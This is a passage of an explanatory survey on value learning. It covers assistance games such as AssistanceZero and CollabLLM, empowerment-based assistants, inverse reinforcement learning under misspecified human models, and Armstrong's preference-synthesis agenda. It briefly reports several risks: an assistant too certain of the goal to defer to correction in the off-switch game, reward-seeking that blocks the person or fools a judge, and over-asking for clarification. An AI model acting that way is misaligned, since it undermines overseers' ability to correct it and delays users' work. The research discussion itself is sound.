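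Their method avoids this limit through a short chain of reasoning. The assistant imagines a person who ignores it and an assistant that learns from that person. It then works out how someone who expected to deal with such an assistant would choose their moves, and interprets the real person's move accordingly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this produces the best possible pair of policies in games where the reasoning gives every goal its own signalling move and making that move does not slow down the task. The proof also assumes that both players are perfectly rational. In these games, finding the solution takes about as much computation as planning the task with the goal already known.

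In calculations for the block-building task, an assistant that gave the correct shape a probability of only 1% could become almost certain of it after one move if the person was highly rational. How rational the person had to be depended on how reliably they expected the assistant to choose its best response. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave open the case where the same move is best for several goals.

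The method makes the assistant easy to steer by making it certain of the goal after the person's first move. In the off-switch game, an assistant that is certain of the goal has no reason to defer to a person who might make a mistake. If the person's first move was a slip, an assistant that reasoned this way would have no reason to let them correct it.

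## Can assistance games be solved at a useful scale?

The off-switch examples are small enough to solve on paper. A useful assistant has to deal with far more possible goals, and exact methods for solving assistance games soon become too slow as the number of goals grows. Until 2025, researchers had solved only small games. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

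### Small games up to 2024

Most earlier assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer, according to Laidlaw and colleagues. These games took place on small two-dimensional grids, with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Their examples include *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2020), by Woodward, Finn and Hausman, and *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, which added language.

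In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' games, a person wants one of four coloured gems, which are often behind locked doors. The assistant can fetch keys and open doors. The person might say "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys, so the assistant has to work out which one they mean:

1. For each possible goal, it makes a plan for the person and itself together.
2. It assumes that the person roughly follows this plan and sometimes describes a small part of it aloud. A language model estimates how likely each part of the plan is to produce the words the person used.
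3. It uses both the person's words and their movements to update the probability of each goal.
4. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal, averaged over these probabilities.

The assistant must not treat its own behaviour as evidence of what the person wants. Otherwise, it might conclude from its own inaction that the person wanted something that required no help.

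Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the method in a household simulator with 6 to 12 possible tasks. It identified goals more accurately than GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images, and its guesses were close to those of human raters. But it checks every goal in turn, which is practical for a dozen goals but not for 10⁴⁰⁰. It also plans as though it will know the goal after its next action, so it does not choose actions in order to learn the goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a similar shortcut and prove that it does not reduce performance in their special class of games, but their test had only two goals.

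### A much larger game

Laidlaw and colleagues' game is played on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. Each position holds one of ten block types, including air. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the finished house, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does. At each step, a player can do nothing, move, break a block or place one. There are over 20,000 actions in total, though most are unavailable at any given moment.

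Both players score 1 for an action that brings the building one step closer to the blueprint and −1 for one that takes it a step further away. The blueprints come from a collection of houses made by people who could build whatever they liked, and Laidlaw and colleagues kept some of them out of training to use as tests. Some help, such as digging a foundation, requires little knowledge of the house, but adding the final decorations requires a lot. The players cannot talk, so the assistant has to learn about the house from how the person builds.

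Laidlaw and colleagues began by simulating the person with a fixed model trained to imitate human players, and looked for the assistant's best response to it. They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in which the assistant plays many games and actions that led to higher rewards become more likely. The assistant easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint, but without the blueprint it learned to do almost nothing.

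The scoring helps explain this. An assistant whose actions are right less than half the time does better by standing still, and early in training its actions are usually wrong. The reward is also very noisy, because it includes points for the person's blocks, which the assistant affects only indirectly, and a game can last 1,500 steps. Even a sensible guess about the house will sometimes lose a point. PPO therefore has to learn to predict the house while also learning to act on its predictions, using a reward that gives little information about either.

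Laidlaw and colleagues improved PPO by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions and adding a training signal for placing the right type of block. This assistant built about 7% of the house, but PPO was no longer solving the assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might have an incentive to stop the person from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

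### How AssistanceZero works

AssistanceZero separates predicting the house from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible future moves. AlphaZero's search requires information about what each move will lead to and how much it will be worth. An assistant lacks this information because the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on the hidden blueprint.

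AssistanceZero's network therefore has four outputs, called heads, all based on the history of the game so far. AlphaZero already had the first two:

- **Policy:** how promising each of the assistant's actions looks.
- **Value:** how much reward the players will earn from now on.
- **Goal:** the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house.
- **Human action:** the probability of each action the person might take next.

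To choose an action, the assistant runs a series of simulations, 100 per move in training. Each one starts from the current history, h, and goes through these steps:

1. Pick the assistant's action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c × π(a | h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Q is the average result of earlier simulations that tried this action, π is the output of the policy head, and c is a constant. N(h, a) is the number of times the search has tried the action, and N(h) is the total for all actions. The second part of the sum favours promising actions that the search has seldom tried.
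2. Draw an action for the person from the human action head, and work out the resulting state.
3. Estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted houses. If a position has a 70% chance of being stone and a 30% chance of being empty, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
4. Repeat until the simulation reaches a history it has not seen before. Use the value head to estimate the rest of the game, and update the averages for every action along the way.

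The assistant then favours the actions that the search tried most often. The network predicts the house again at each new history, so the search can account for what the person's later actions would reveal.

Training minimises the sum of five penalties, or loss terms, averaged over the steps of the recorded games:

| Loss term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Differences between the policy head and the choices made by the search | 1 |
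| Value | The squared error in the predicted future reward | 0.01 |
| Goal | Giving a low probability to the true house | 3 |
| Earlier goal predictions | Moving away from the prediction made when the game was recorded | Rises from 0 to 30 |
| Human action | Giving a low probability to what the person did | 1 |

The fourth term is there because the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. In a smaller test, removing this term lowered the share of the house built by the assistant from about 25% to 18%. Removing the network's memory of earlier steps lowered it to about zero.

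With the first simulated person, AssistanceZero did far better than PPO on houses it had not seen in training:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's place and break actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Standard PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

AssistanceZero did just as well in these tests when it used only its policy head, without search. Its advantage therefore comes from its training, and it does not need extra computation while helping.

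### Choosing a simulated person

An assistant that works well with a simulated person may still fail with a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behavior, of three kinds. Two used reinforcement learning (PPO and AlphaZero) to build houses as efficiently as possible. Three imitated recordings of real players. The last three combined imitation with planning, using a method called piKL. The recordings covered 18 sessions with five people, who built alone in half of the sessions and with an experienced player's help in the other half. One imitation model learned from the solo sessions, one from the assisted sessions, and one from all 18. Each was also the basis for one of the piKL models.

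The table compares the two reinforcement learning models, the imitation and piKL models that used all the recordings, and real players. The prediction error is cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the actions people took.

| Model of the person | Prediction error | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
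| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation and planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real players | – | 42% | 95% |

The reinforcement learning models built much faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. The imitation model predicted people best but built too slowly, apparently because small errors added up over a long game. piKL uses the imitation model to suggest actions a person might take, then searches among them for ones that make progress on the house. This corrects many of the errors while keeping the behaviour humanlike. The model built faster than people when one setting gave more weight to reward, and more slowly when it gave more weight to imitation.

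Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all eight. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the two reinforcement learning models produced the worst. This is a problem for much of the theory of assistance games, which assumes that people are rational or nearly so.

piKL plans as though the other player will do nothing, so the people it simulates never plan to teach the assistant. AssistanceZero looks for the best response to one fixed model of a person, which is easier than finding the best pair of policies for the whole game.

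### Tests with real players

Sixteen people took part in the main study. After a practice round, each person built the same house four times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with a human expert, and with an assistant trained by imitation. The order varied between participants, who were not told anything about their assistants. They rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
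|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone, and they were impressed by how it learned from corrections. Laidlaw and colleagues show one game in which the assistant builds the walls one block too high. When the player breaks one of the extra blocks, the assistant helps remove the others.

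The imitation-trained assistant learned in two stages that mimic the early stages of training a chatbot. It first learned to predict a simulated builder's actions without seeing the blueprint, then to copy the expert helper from the recordings. Only nine recorded sessions included this helper, whereas AssistanceZero trained for about eight million simulated steps. The study shows that AssistanceZero can help real people, but because of this difference in training, it is weaker evidence that assistance games are better than imitation in general.

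Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF. They explained that raters would have had to judge single actions, more than half of which are usually movements, and that it is hard to say whether a step left is more helpful than a step up. This is reasonable, but without the comparison it is still unclear whether assistance games work better than RLHF, the method they are supposed to replace.

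A larger limitation for ambitious value learning is that training AssistanceZero requires the right answers. It learns from thousands of simulated games in which the simulator has the true house and can score every block. The test houses also come from the same collection as the training houses. To train an assistant on human values in this way, developers would need a realistic range of complete value systems, a way to score outcomes under each one, and a model of how someone with those values would behave. AssistanceZero does not provide these, though it makes a large assistance game much easier to solve once they are available.

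### Assistance games for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a way to apply the method to chatbots. The players' actions would be their messages, and the state would be the conversation so far. The hidden goal would be a written description of a task, taken from a large collection. One language model would play a user with that task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass.

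The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation. It would also gain less from fooling the user, because the judge would know the real task. If some of the tests were hidden from the user, the assistant would benefit from fixing bugs that the user had not noticed. But an answer that fooled the judge would still earn full reward, so this plan relies on the judge being hard to fool.

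In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) built a system much like this, although they do not describe it as an assistance game. A language model plays a user with a hidden goal, such as writing a particular article. For each reply the assistant might give, the system simulates the next few turns and scores the resulting conversations. The score combines task success, a penalty for length, and another model's rating of how interactive the assistant was. Training favours replies that lead to higher-scoring conversations.

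In one example, a user asks for code to split a text file into words. A reward for immediate helpfulness gives a higher score to an answer that makes several unrequested changes to the text, while the longer-term reward gives a higher score to a reply that first asks what the user wants.

Wu and colleagues report that their method improved task performance by an average of 18.5% relative to the best baselines, though baseline scores were low. One version passed 13.0% of the coding tasks, compared with 11.0% for the same base model prompted to ask questions. In a study of 201 people writing documents, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

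The assistant also learned to ask for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, it did so for 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training. But the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%. The bonus for interactivity may contribute to this. In a true assistance game, a question is worth asking only if the answer is likely to improve the result.

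CollabLLM still learns what people want, in the narrow sense that the model gets better at finding out each user's goal. Unlike Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' assistant, it does not keep an explicit list of possible goals with probabilities, so it is harder to check its confidence in a goal or which goals it has ruled out.

Simulated users bring back the problem of choosing a human model. According to *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), language models trained as assistants are too cooperative when they play users. They state their requests clearly and directly, which makes the assistant's job easier than it should be. The paper instead trains models to play users, and these models express their requests more indirectly and reveal them over several turns. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) gives its simulated users beliefs, goals and circumstances that change over time and are hidden from the assistant. *Training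 User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulated users that rate each reply before answering it, and these ratings are meant to match real people's. If developers used such ratings as the reward, the assistant would again learn to win approval, as in RLHF.

### Helping without inferring goals

Another line of work trains an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, which is how much their actions influence what happens next. The assistant doesn't need to learn what the person wants. Suppose someone is equally likely to try the door on their left or the door on their right. If both doors are locked, they stay in the same room either way, so their empowerment is zero. If the assistant unlocks the doors, each choice leads to a different room. Knowing the person's choice now provides one bit of information about where they end up, so the assistant has raised their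 empowerment to one bit without learning which room they prefer.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to estimate this influence in larger environments. The system learns to predict future states both with and without the person's current action as an input. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two predictions, which shows how much the action matters.

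They tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare meals together, with a simulated person trained on human play. These are the average rewards in the three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferring the reward | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

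The method that inferred a reward did slightly better than random actions in the first kitchen, about the same in the second, and much worse in the third. This result is for one method, and the test did not include real people.

Myers and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, high empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward for the person. The proof assumes that the person is noisily rational and can reach every state, and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all the states. The last assumption is unrealistic, because people care about a few outcomes far more than most others. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who want a child, which will limit where they can go on holiday. An assistant should not discourage them for that reason. The researchers also warn that someone could reverse the objective and use it to weaken political opponents.

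*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to programming assistants that suggest the next piece of code. The method picks a random point in an existing program and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the following text is. It then trains the assistant to supply the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. The assistant learns to write the obvious parts and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

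In a study of 18 programmers, 78% said they preferred this assistant to an untrained model whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text). The assistant made fewer suggestions than the untrained model, about 208 per person compared with 333, but programmers accepted a larger share of them, 8.1% compared with 6.2%. They also deleted less of the code they had accepted. The study did not include an assistant that tried to infer the programmer's goal, so it cannot show whether ignoring goals is better.

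Ellis and colleagues also ran tests with simulated programmers. Their abstract reports an average improvement of 192% in the share of problems solved, compared with a model trained to copy fixed lengths of code. The detailed results show smaller improvements over a model trained on the next 20 tokens, ranging from 31% to 191% depending on which models played the assistant and the programmer. All the tests used competition-style problems, which can be quite different from everyday programming.

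Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a special case of an assistance game, where the person's influence stands in for their reward. But empowerment-based assistants do not learn values. They may be useful when a person is there to make the important decisions, whereas ambitious value learning is meant to produce an AI that could act well without being told what to do each time.

### Algorithms with guarantees

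AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to find a good policy. The algorithms by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have the 63% guarantee described earlier, but only for a much simpler game of many short rounds, in which the assistant never sees the person's preference but both players see the reward after each round.

Even this game has too many pairs of policies to check one by one. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵ pairs, or about 30 billion. The algorithms avoid this search by treating the assistant's policy as a menu that lists one response for each human action. The person picks whichever item suits their current preference. Adding an item helps less when the menu already contains good options, and efficient methods can find a nearly optimal menu when gains diminish in this way.

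The two players also have to learn the same menu without a common planner. The person's algorithm works out a good menu from past preferences and rarely changes it, so the assistant has time to learn the right responses by trial and error. Ignoring smaller factors, halving the average shortfall from the 63% target takes about 16 times as many rounds. It takes only about four times as many if the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person announce each new menu through a sequence of actions.

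These guarantees require the person to follow an algorithm too, and no one has shown that people behave this way. The assistant learns which response to give to each action without having to work out the person's preferences. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of a long interaction with a fixed preference, which is closer to the problem of learning someone's values.

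## How well can values be inferred from people who make mistakes?

Since no simple model of human behavior fits real people, researchers at Berkeley looked for more kinds of evidence and tested how much a wrong model affects the inferred values. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate at Oxford proved that even a tiny error in the model can lead to a very large error in those values.

### Boltzmann rationality

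The standard human model is Boltzmann rationality, a precise version of noisy rationality. It assumes that the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward. If r(c) is the reward from option c, the probability that the person chooses it is

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′)),

where the sum covers all the options. The number β represents how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the formula as the most random pattern of choice for someone whose choices fall short of the best by a given average amount.

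With two options, only the difference between their rewards matters. Suppose tea is worth 2 more than coffee to someone with a β of 1. They will choose tea with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88% of the time. A learner that watches long enough will learn the 88% figure, but it has to assume a value of β to work out the difference in reward.

The last column of the table is for a learner who knows that the difference is 2 but not which drink the person prefers. The learner starts at 50% and sees the person choose tea once.

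| Assumed β | Inferred difference in reward | Confidence in tea after one choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 73% |
| 1 (correct) | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 1 | 98% |

A learner that overestimates β therefore underestimates how much the person cares, and becomes too confident about which option they prefer. But after observing enough choices, it still ranks the options correctly.

The inferred order can be wrong when people are more careful about some decisions than others. Suppose the same person chooses between two insurance plans, one of which is worth 4 more to them. The plans are confusing, so their β for this decision is only 0.25, and they choose the better plan 73% of the time. A learner that assumes a β of 1 for every decision will infer a difference of 1. The choice of drink will then appear to matter twice as much to them as the choice of insurance, when it actually matters half as much.

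### Other kinds of evidence

Jeon and colleagues pointed out that the same formula applies to many kinds of behaviour besides demonstrations. The learner needs to know which options the person had and what each would have meant for the robot's behaviour. For example:

- **Comparisons.** The options are the two behaviours that the person is asked to compare.
- **Corrections.** Someone pushes a robot's arm away from a rug. The options are all the pushes they could have given, and the robot works out how each would have changed the rest of its path.
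- **Handwritten rewards.** A designer chooses one reward function out of many, and each stands for the behaviour it would produce.
- **Switching off.** The person can press the switch or do nothing. Pressing it means that the robot stops where it is, while doing nothing means that it carries on.

Suppose that stopping is worth 0, the robot's plan is worth either 3 or −3, and β is 1. The person will press the switch 95% of the time if the plan is bad and 5% of the time if it is good. If the person presses the switch, a robot that was 90% sure its plan was good should become 69% sure that the plan is bad.

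By the same reasoning, the robot would treat silence as approval, even if the person had left the room and could not press the switch. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a learner may be wrong about the person's options when nobody has listed them.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, showed how a robot could learn what people want without watching anyone. Designers easily forget to tell a robot what not to do, such as breaking things while it cleans. But people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot can treat those surroundings as evidence of what they want. On the TalkRL podcast, Shah imagined a robot that comes to Earth knowing physics but nothing about humans. It finds a vase on a table, where a small push would break it. Since the vase is still intact, people have probably been careful not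 to knock it over.

The method is IRL with only the final state as data. The learner considers the histories that could have led to this state and infers which reward functions would have made them likely. For instance, suppose people who don't care about the vase would break it on 5% of days, and people who do care never would. After 30 days, the chance of finding it intact is 21% if they don't care and 100% if they do. A robot that initially assigned a 50% probability to people caring about the vase would raise this to 82% on finding it intact after 30 days, or to 99% after 100 days.

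To draw this conclusion, the robot has to know what people were able to change. If it overestimated their abilities, it might infer from the existence of a disease that they wanted it.

Most of the researchers on these two papers were at Berkeley. Jeon and one of Shah's co-authors, Jordan Alexander, were at Stanford, and Krasheninnikov was at the University of Amsterdam.

### When irrationality helps

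Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a perfectly rational person is often not the easiest to learn values from. They used simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check the learner's answer. Each simulated person had one bias, such as short-sightedness, optimism, or an exaggerated belief in their control over chance events.

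Chan and colleagues first tested these people in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. They gave the learner the correct model of each person's bias. After 30 actions, every bias except one could, at the right strength, make the learner more accurate than it was with a perfectly rational person. The exception was a bias that makes people less sensitive to gains and losses and can make losses feel larger than equal gains.

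A driving simulation shows why this happens. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four possible reward functions, so the learner gave the true one a probability of about 25%, no better than guessing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, so the learner gave the true reward function a probability of about 50% (both figures are geometric averages).

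The benefit depends on knowing about the bias. When the learner assumed Boltzmann rationality instead, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they do not see a larger one further away. The learner wrongly concludes that the person values the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

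The learner often did much better than under the Boltzmann assumption even when it was given only the type of bias, not its strength. It even did better when it assumed the wrong one of two forms of short-sightedness. This is encouraging, but real people have a mixture of biases, some of which psychologists may not have discovered yet.

Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases from data. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and others concluded in 2019 that this is difficult without prior knowledge, even with demonstrations from several similar tasks.

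### Do better models give better answers?

Hong and colleagues proved that a small error in the human model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. In tasks with a continuous range of actions, a person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts while the learner's squared error is more than half the largest possible. The proof uses a very unusual person, whose behaviour differs from the model only in a tiny range around the actions the learner happens to see.

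They then found a condition that rules out such cases:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the person and the model

The divergence measures how much the person's choice probabilities differ from the model's in the situations the person encounters. The constant c is larger when actions distinguish more sharply between possible rewards. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error.

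The condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that each action is evidence for a single range of rewards. It can fail even in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a grid in which going up is the best move if an unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so seeing someone go up is evidence for two separate ranges.

In their experiments, more accurate models of people did lead to more accurate inferred rewards. Some experiments used simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated the risk of slipping into lava. Another used data from ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. The players often crashed before reaching the pad because they did not allow properly for gravity, so a learner that expected expert flying could easily misjudge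 where they were trying to land.

Hong and colleagues trained a model to imitate the ten players. The learner first assumed that the pilot was near-perfect, and they gradually replaced that assumption with the imitation model. The learner's estimate of the pad's position became more accurate as the assumption improved. But the learner had only one number to find, and each change moved its model of the players directly towards the correct one. Researchers who try to improve a model of human psychology do not know the right direction in advance.

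### Which errors are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that knows exactly how a person behaves in one environment. Any mistake it makes must therefore come from the human model or from the limits of behaviour as evidence. They proved that:

- A learner that assumes perfect rationality has no guarantee of finding the right reward function if that assumption is wrong in any way.
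- A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will find a reward function with the right best policy as long as the person's most likely action is always the best one. This holds even if their other choices do not fit the formula.
- The same learner is sure to rank every policy correctly only if its sole mistake is a wrong value of β that applies to all decisions equally.

In the earlier example, the learner still correctly identifies the better drink and the better insurance plan. It goes wrong only when it has to give up one to get the other.

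None of the standard models can tolerate an error in the discount factor for later rewards. A follow-up paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measured how large the resulting mistakes could be. Its scale runs from 0, for two reward functions that rank all policies the same way, to 1, for exact opposites. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the learner cannot guarantee an error below 0.5.

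For example, suppose a reward function gives a reward of 980 for stepping into a doorway and a penalty of 1,000 for stepping out one step later. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 98%, meaning that people value a reward one step later at 98% of its immediate value, the penalty counts as 980 on entry. The reward and penalty then cancel and would not affect anyone's behaviour, so the learner cannot rule them out. But if the person's true discount factor is 99%, the penalty counts as 990, and this reward function makes every trip through the doorway a net loss of 10. Larger rewards and penalties would make the mistake larger, even if the two discount factors were much closer together.

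An error about how the world works has a similar effect. A bonus of 100 for heads and a charge of 100 for tails cancel out if the coin is fair, but each toss is worth 2 on average if heads comes up 51% of the time. Skalse and Abate proved that the same limit of 0.5 applies when the learner is slightly wrong about the probabilities of each action's outcomes.

### When small errors stay small

These theorems seem to contradict Hong and colleagues' proof that, under their log-concavity condition, a small error in the discount factor has a limited effect. The main difference is which reward functions the learner considers. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the learner looked for a single number, such as the position of a landing pad, so it could never infer hidden rewards in doorways. Their proof also assumes that only one reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this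 is false in most real cases, and that nobody has shown how often the log-concavity condition holds.

Skalse and Abate's worst-case results show that a learner has no guarantee of being right, but not that it will usually go wrong. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding strange reward functions might avoid some of the problems, provided the true one isn't excluded too.

Small errors are therefore most likely to stay small in narrow tasks, where designers can list the plausible goals and know how the environment works. This is consistent with the Minecraft assistant's success in helping real players despite its imperfect model of humans. Ambitious value learning needs a set of candidate goals broad enough to include everything people care about. A preference for simple reward functions would exclude the payments in the doorway but might also exclude human values.

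Even a perfect model of human behavior would not be enough for an AI that has to act in new conditions. Skalse and Abate proved that, with the standard models, a reward function learned in one environment may recommend the wrong policy when the effects of actions change. If the learner saw people bet only on fair coins, it could not rule out a reward function with a bonus for heads and an equal charge for tails, which would matter once someone used a biased coin. They cite earlier work showing that a learner can reduce this ambiguity by combining evidence from several environments.

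## How would the 2019 agenda turn one person's preferences into a utility function?

If behaviour is poor evidence of what people want, a learner could look for better evidence in how they think. Armstrong proposed this in June 2019 in his Research Agenda v0.9, a plan for building a utility function from the comparisons one person makes in their head. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he divided the work into two parts, first finding the pieces of a person's preferences and then fitting them together. He said that people tend to have strong opinions about the second part, but that the first matters more because it defines what the pieces are.

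### Preferences inside mental models

The agenda would build the utility function from partial preferences. For example, someone deciding whether to invite a friend to the cinema pictures themselves at the film with and without the friend. Almost nothing else affects this comparison, so the preference is real but very narrow.

Armstrong's post *One-step hypothetical preferences* makes this more precise. A mental model is a short list of properties, each with a range of possible values. A person gossiping about four friends might keep track of who is sleeping with whom and which of the others know. The person's judgement, J, compares two descriptions, s and t, which fix some of these properties and leave the rest open. The person prefers s if J(s, t) is positive and t if it is negative. The size of J(s, t) is the weight of the preference, which Armstrong admits is difficult to define. Swapping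 the two descriptions changes only the sign, so J(s, t) = −J(t, s).

A commenter doubted this last rule because someone might prefer an apple today and an orange tomorrow. Armstrong replied that such a preference depends on circumstances, which the descriptions can include. The commenter accepted this but worried that the formalism might hide other mistakes that are harder to notice.

Armstrong calls it a normative assumption that these judgements are what a person wants. People choose to define preferences this way, and no fact about the universe forces them to. The assumption gets around his impossibility result with Mindermann because that result concerned behaviour, whereas mental models are inside the brain. The man who always takes a second helping might think "I'd be better off without this" as he reaches for the dish. That thought counts as a preference for less food, whatever he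 does next. If he also thinks the food looks delicious, that counts too, and the second part of the agenda has to weigh the two preferences against each other.

### Connecting thoughts to the world

An AI that could observe the man's brain would still need to know which activity in it stands for food. This is a version of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols in a mind refer to things outside it. Armstrong suggested approaching it by experiment. If a pattern of brain activity stands for rabbits, it should help predict when a rabbit is nearby or when the person is about to talk about one. If a pattern labelled "hunger" does not predict eating, the label is wrong. Researchers would have to avoid very complicated patterns, because if they allowed enough complexity, they could find a pattern that happened to match almost anything.

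Grounding gets harder in unfamiliar situations. Most concepts link several things that usually occur together, and Armstrong calls these links a web of connotations. People who prefer "natural" products, for example, often assume that natural things are healthy, traditional and non-polluting. In a very different world, "natural" might mean little, but an AI could still apply the preferences for health and clean air. Other concepts are harder to separate into simpler preferences. Armstrong imagined a subspecies bred to want to be slaves but not to enjoy it. Slavery is normally forced on people, and people normally enjoy getting what they want, so our usual reasons for judging slavery conflict in this case. He thought the hardest feature of human values was that people do not yet have preferences about many of the situations a powerful AI could create.

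### Questions that change people as little as possible

People have only a few comparisons in mind at any moment. Armstrong would fill the gaps with one-step hypotheticals, short prompts that make a person imagine a situation and judge it. The prompt could be a friend's question, an email or something on television. One of his examples is whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers suddenly found a living tribe. The person has to think about the question but need not answer it. Nobody could put all these questions to a real person, so the AI would estimate most of the reactions.

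The prompts have to be short because questions can create preferences as well as reveal them. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) considered someone's attitude to a violin and thought an AI could ask one question, or maybe two, before the attitude changed and made further answers unreliable. A commenter asked whether the earlier answers might be the unreliable ones. The question matters because the agenda favours first reactions, and people may have a better idea of what they want after thinking for longer.

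Long answers are also harder to use. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of choosing between a human life and a sacred relic. One person might immediately judge that no object with only sentimental value is worth a life. Another might judge that the relic is worth more than even ten lives because millions have worshipped it. Each of these judgments is a single comparison in a single model. A person who reasons through several such points before deciding has expressed a composite preference, which the AI would have to separate into its parts.

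Armstrong expected some of a person's answers to contradict each other, depending on how the question was worded and the day it was asked. He thought the pattern of contradictions was also information about the person, so he did not consider the answers random. He would give less weight to judgements about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, even if the person felt certain about them.

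### Adding the pieces together

The AI would next group similar partial preferences and extend each group to cover every possible situation. A fear of being mugged in a particular alley might become a general dislike of violence and theft. Each extended preference then gives every outcome a score, u, and the AI adds up the scores according to their weights, w:

U(outcome) = w₁ × u₁(outcome) + w₂ × u₂(outcome) + …

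Before adding, the AI has to put the scores on a common scale, because the units of a utility function are arbitrary. In the interview, Armstrong said that he was using mean-max normalisation, which gives the average outcome a score of 0 and the best possible outcome a score of 1:

u = (value − average value) / (best value − average value)

Suppose someone is choosing between two jobs and gives money a weight of 3 and family time a weight of 4. The average job pays £40,000, which scores 0 on money, and the best pays £100,000, which scores 1. Job A pays £100,000, so it scores 1 on money, but 0 on family time. Job B pays £40,000, so it scores 0 on money, but 0.6 on family time.

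| | Job A | Job B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 3 × 1 = 3 | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 | A |
| Weight of money halved | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 | B |
| Weight of money halved, money scale doubled | 1.5 × 2 = 3 | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 | A |

In the second row, the person wishes they cared less about money, which is a meta-preference, so the AI halves the weight on money. In the third row, a different normalisation method doubles every score for money, which cancels the effect of the wish.

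Normalisation can also change the result even when the method stays the same. With the original weights, adding a job that pays £160,000 to the possible outcomes, while the average stays at £40,000, lowers Job A's money score to 60/120, or 0.5. Job A's total falls to 1.5, and Job B wins. This is the same effect that the person's wish to care less about money had, even though nobody has offered them the £160,000 job.

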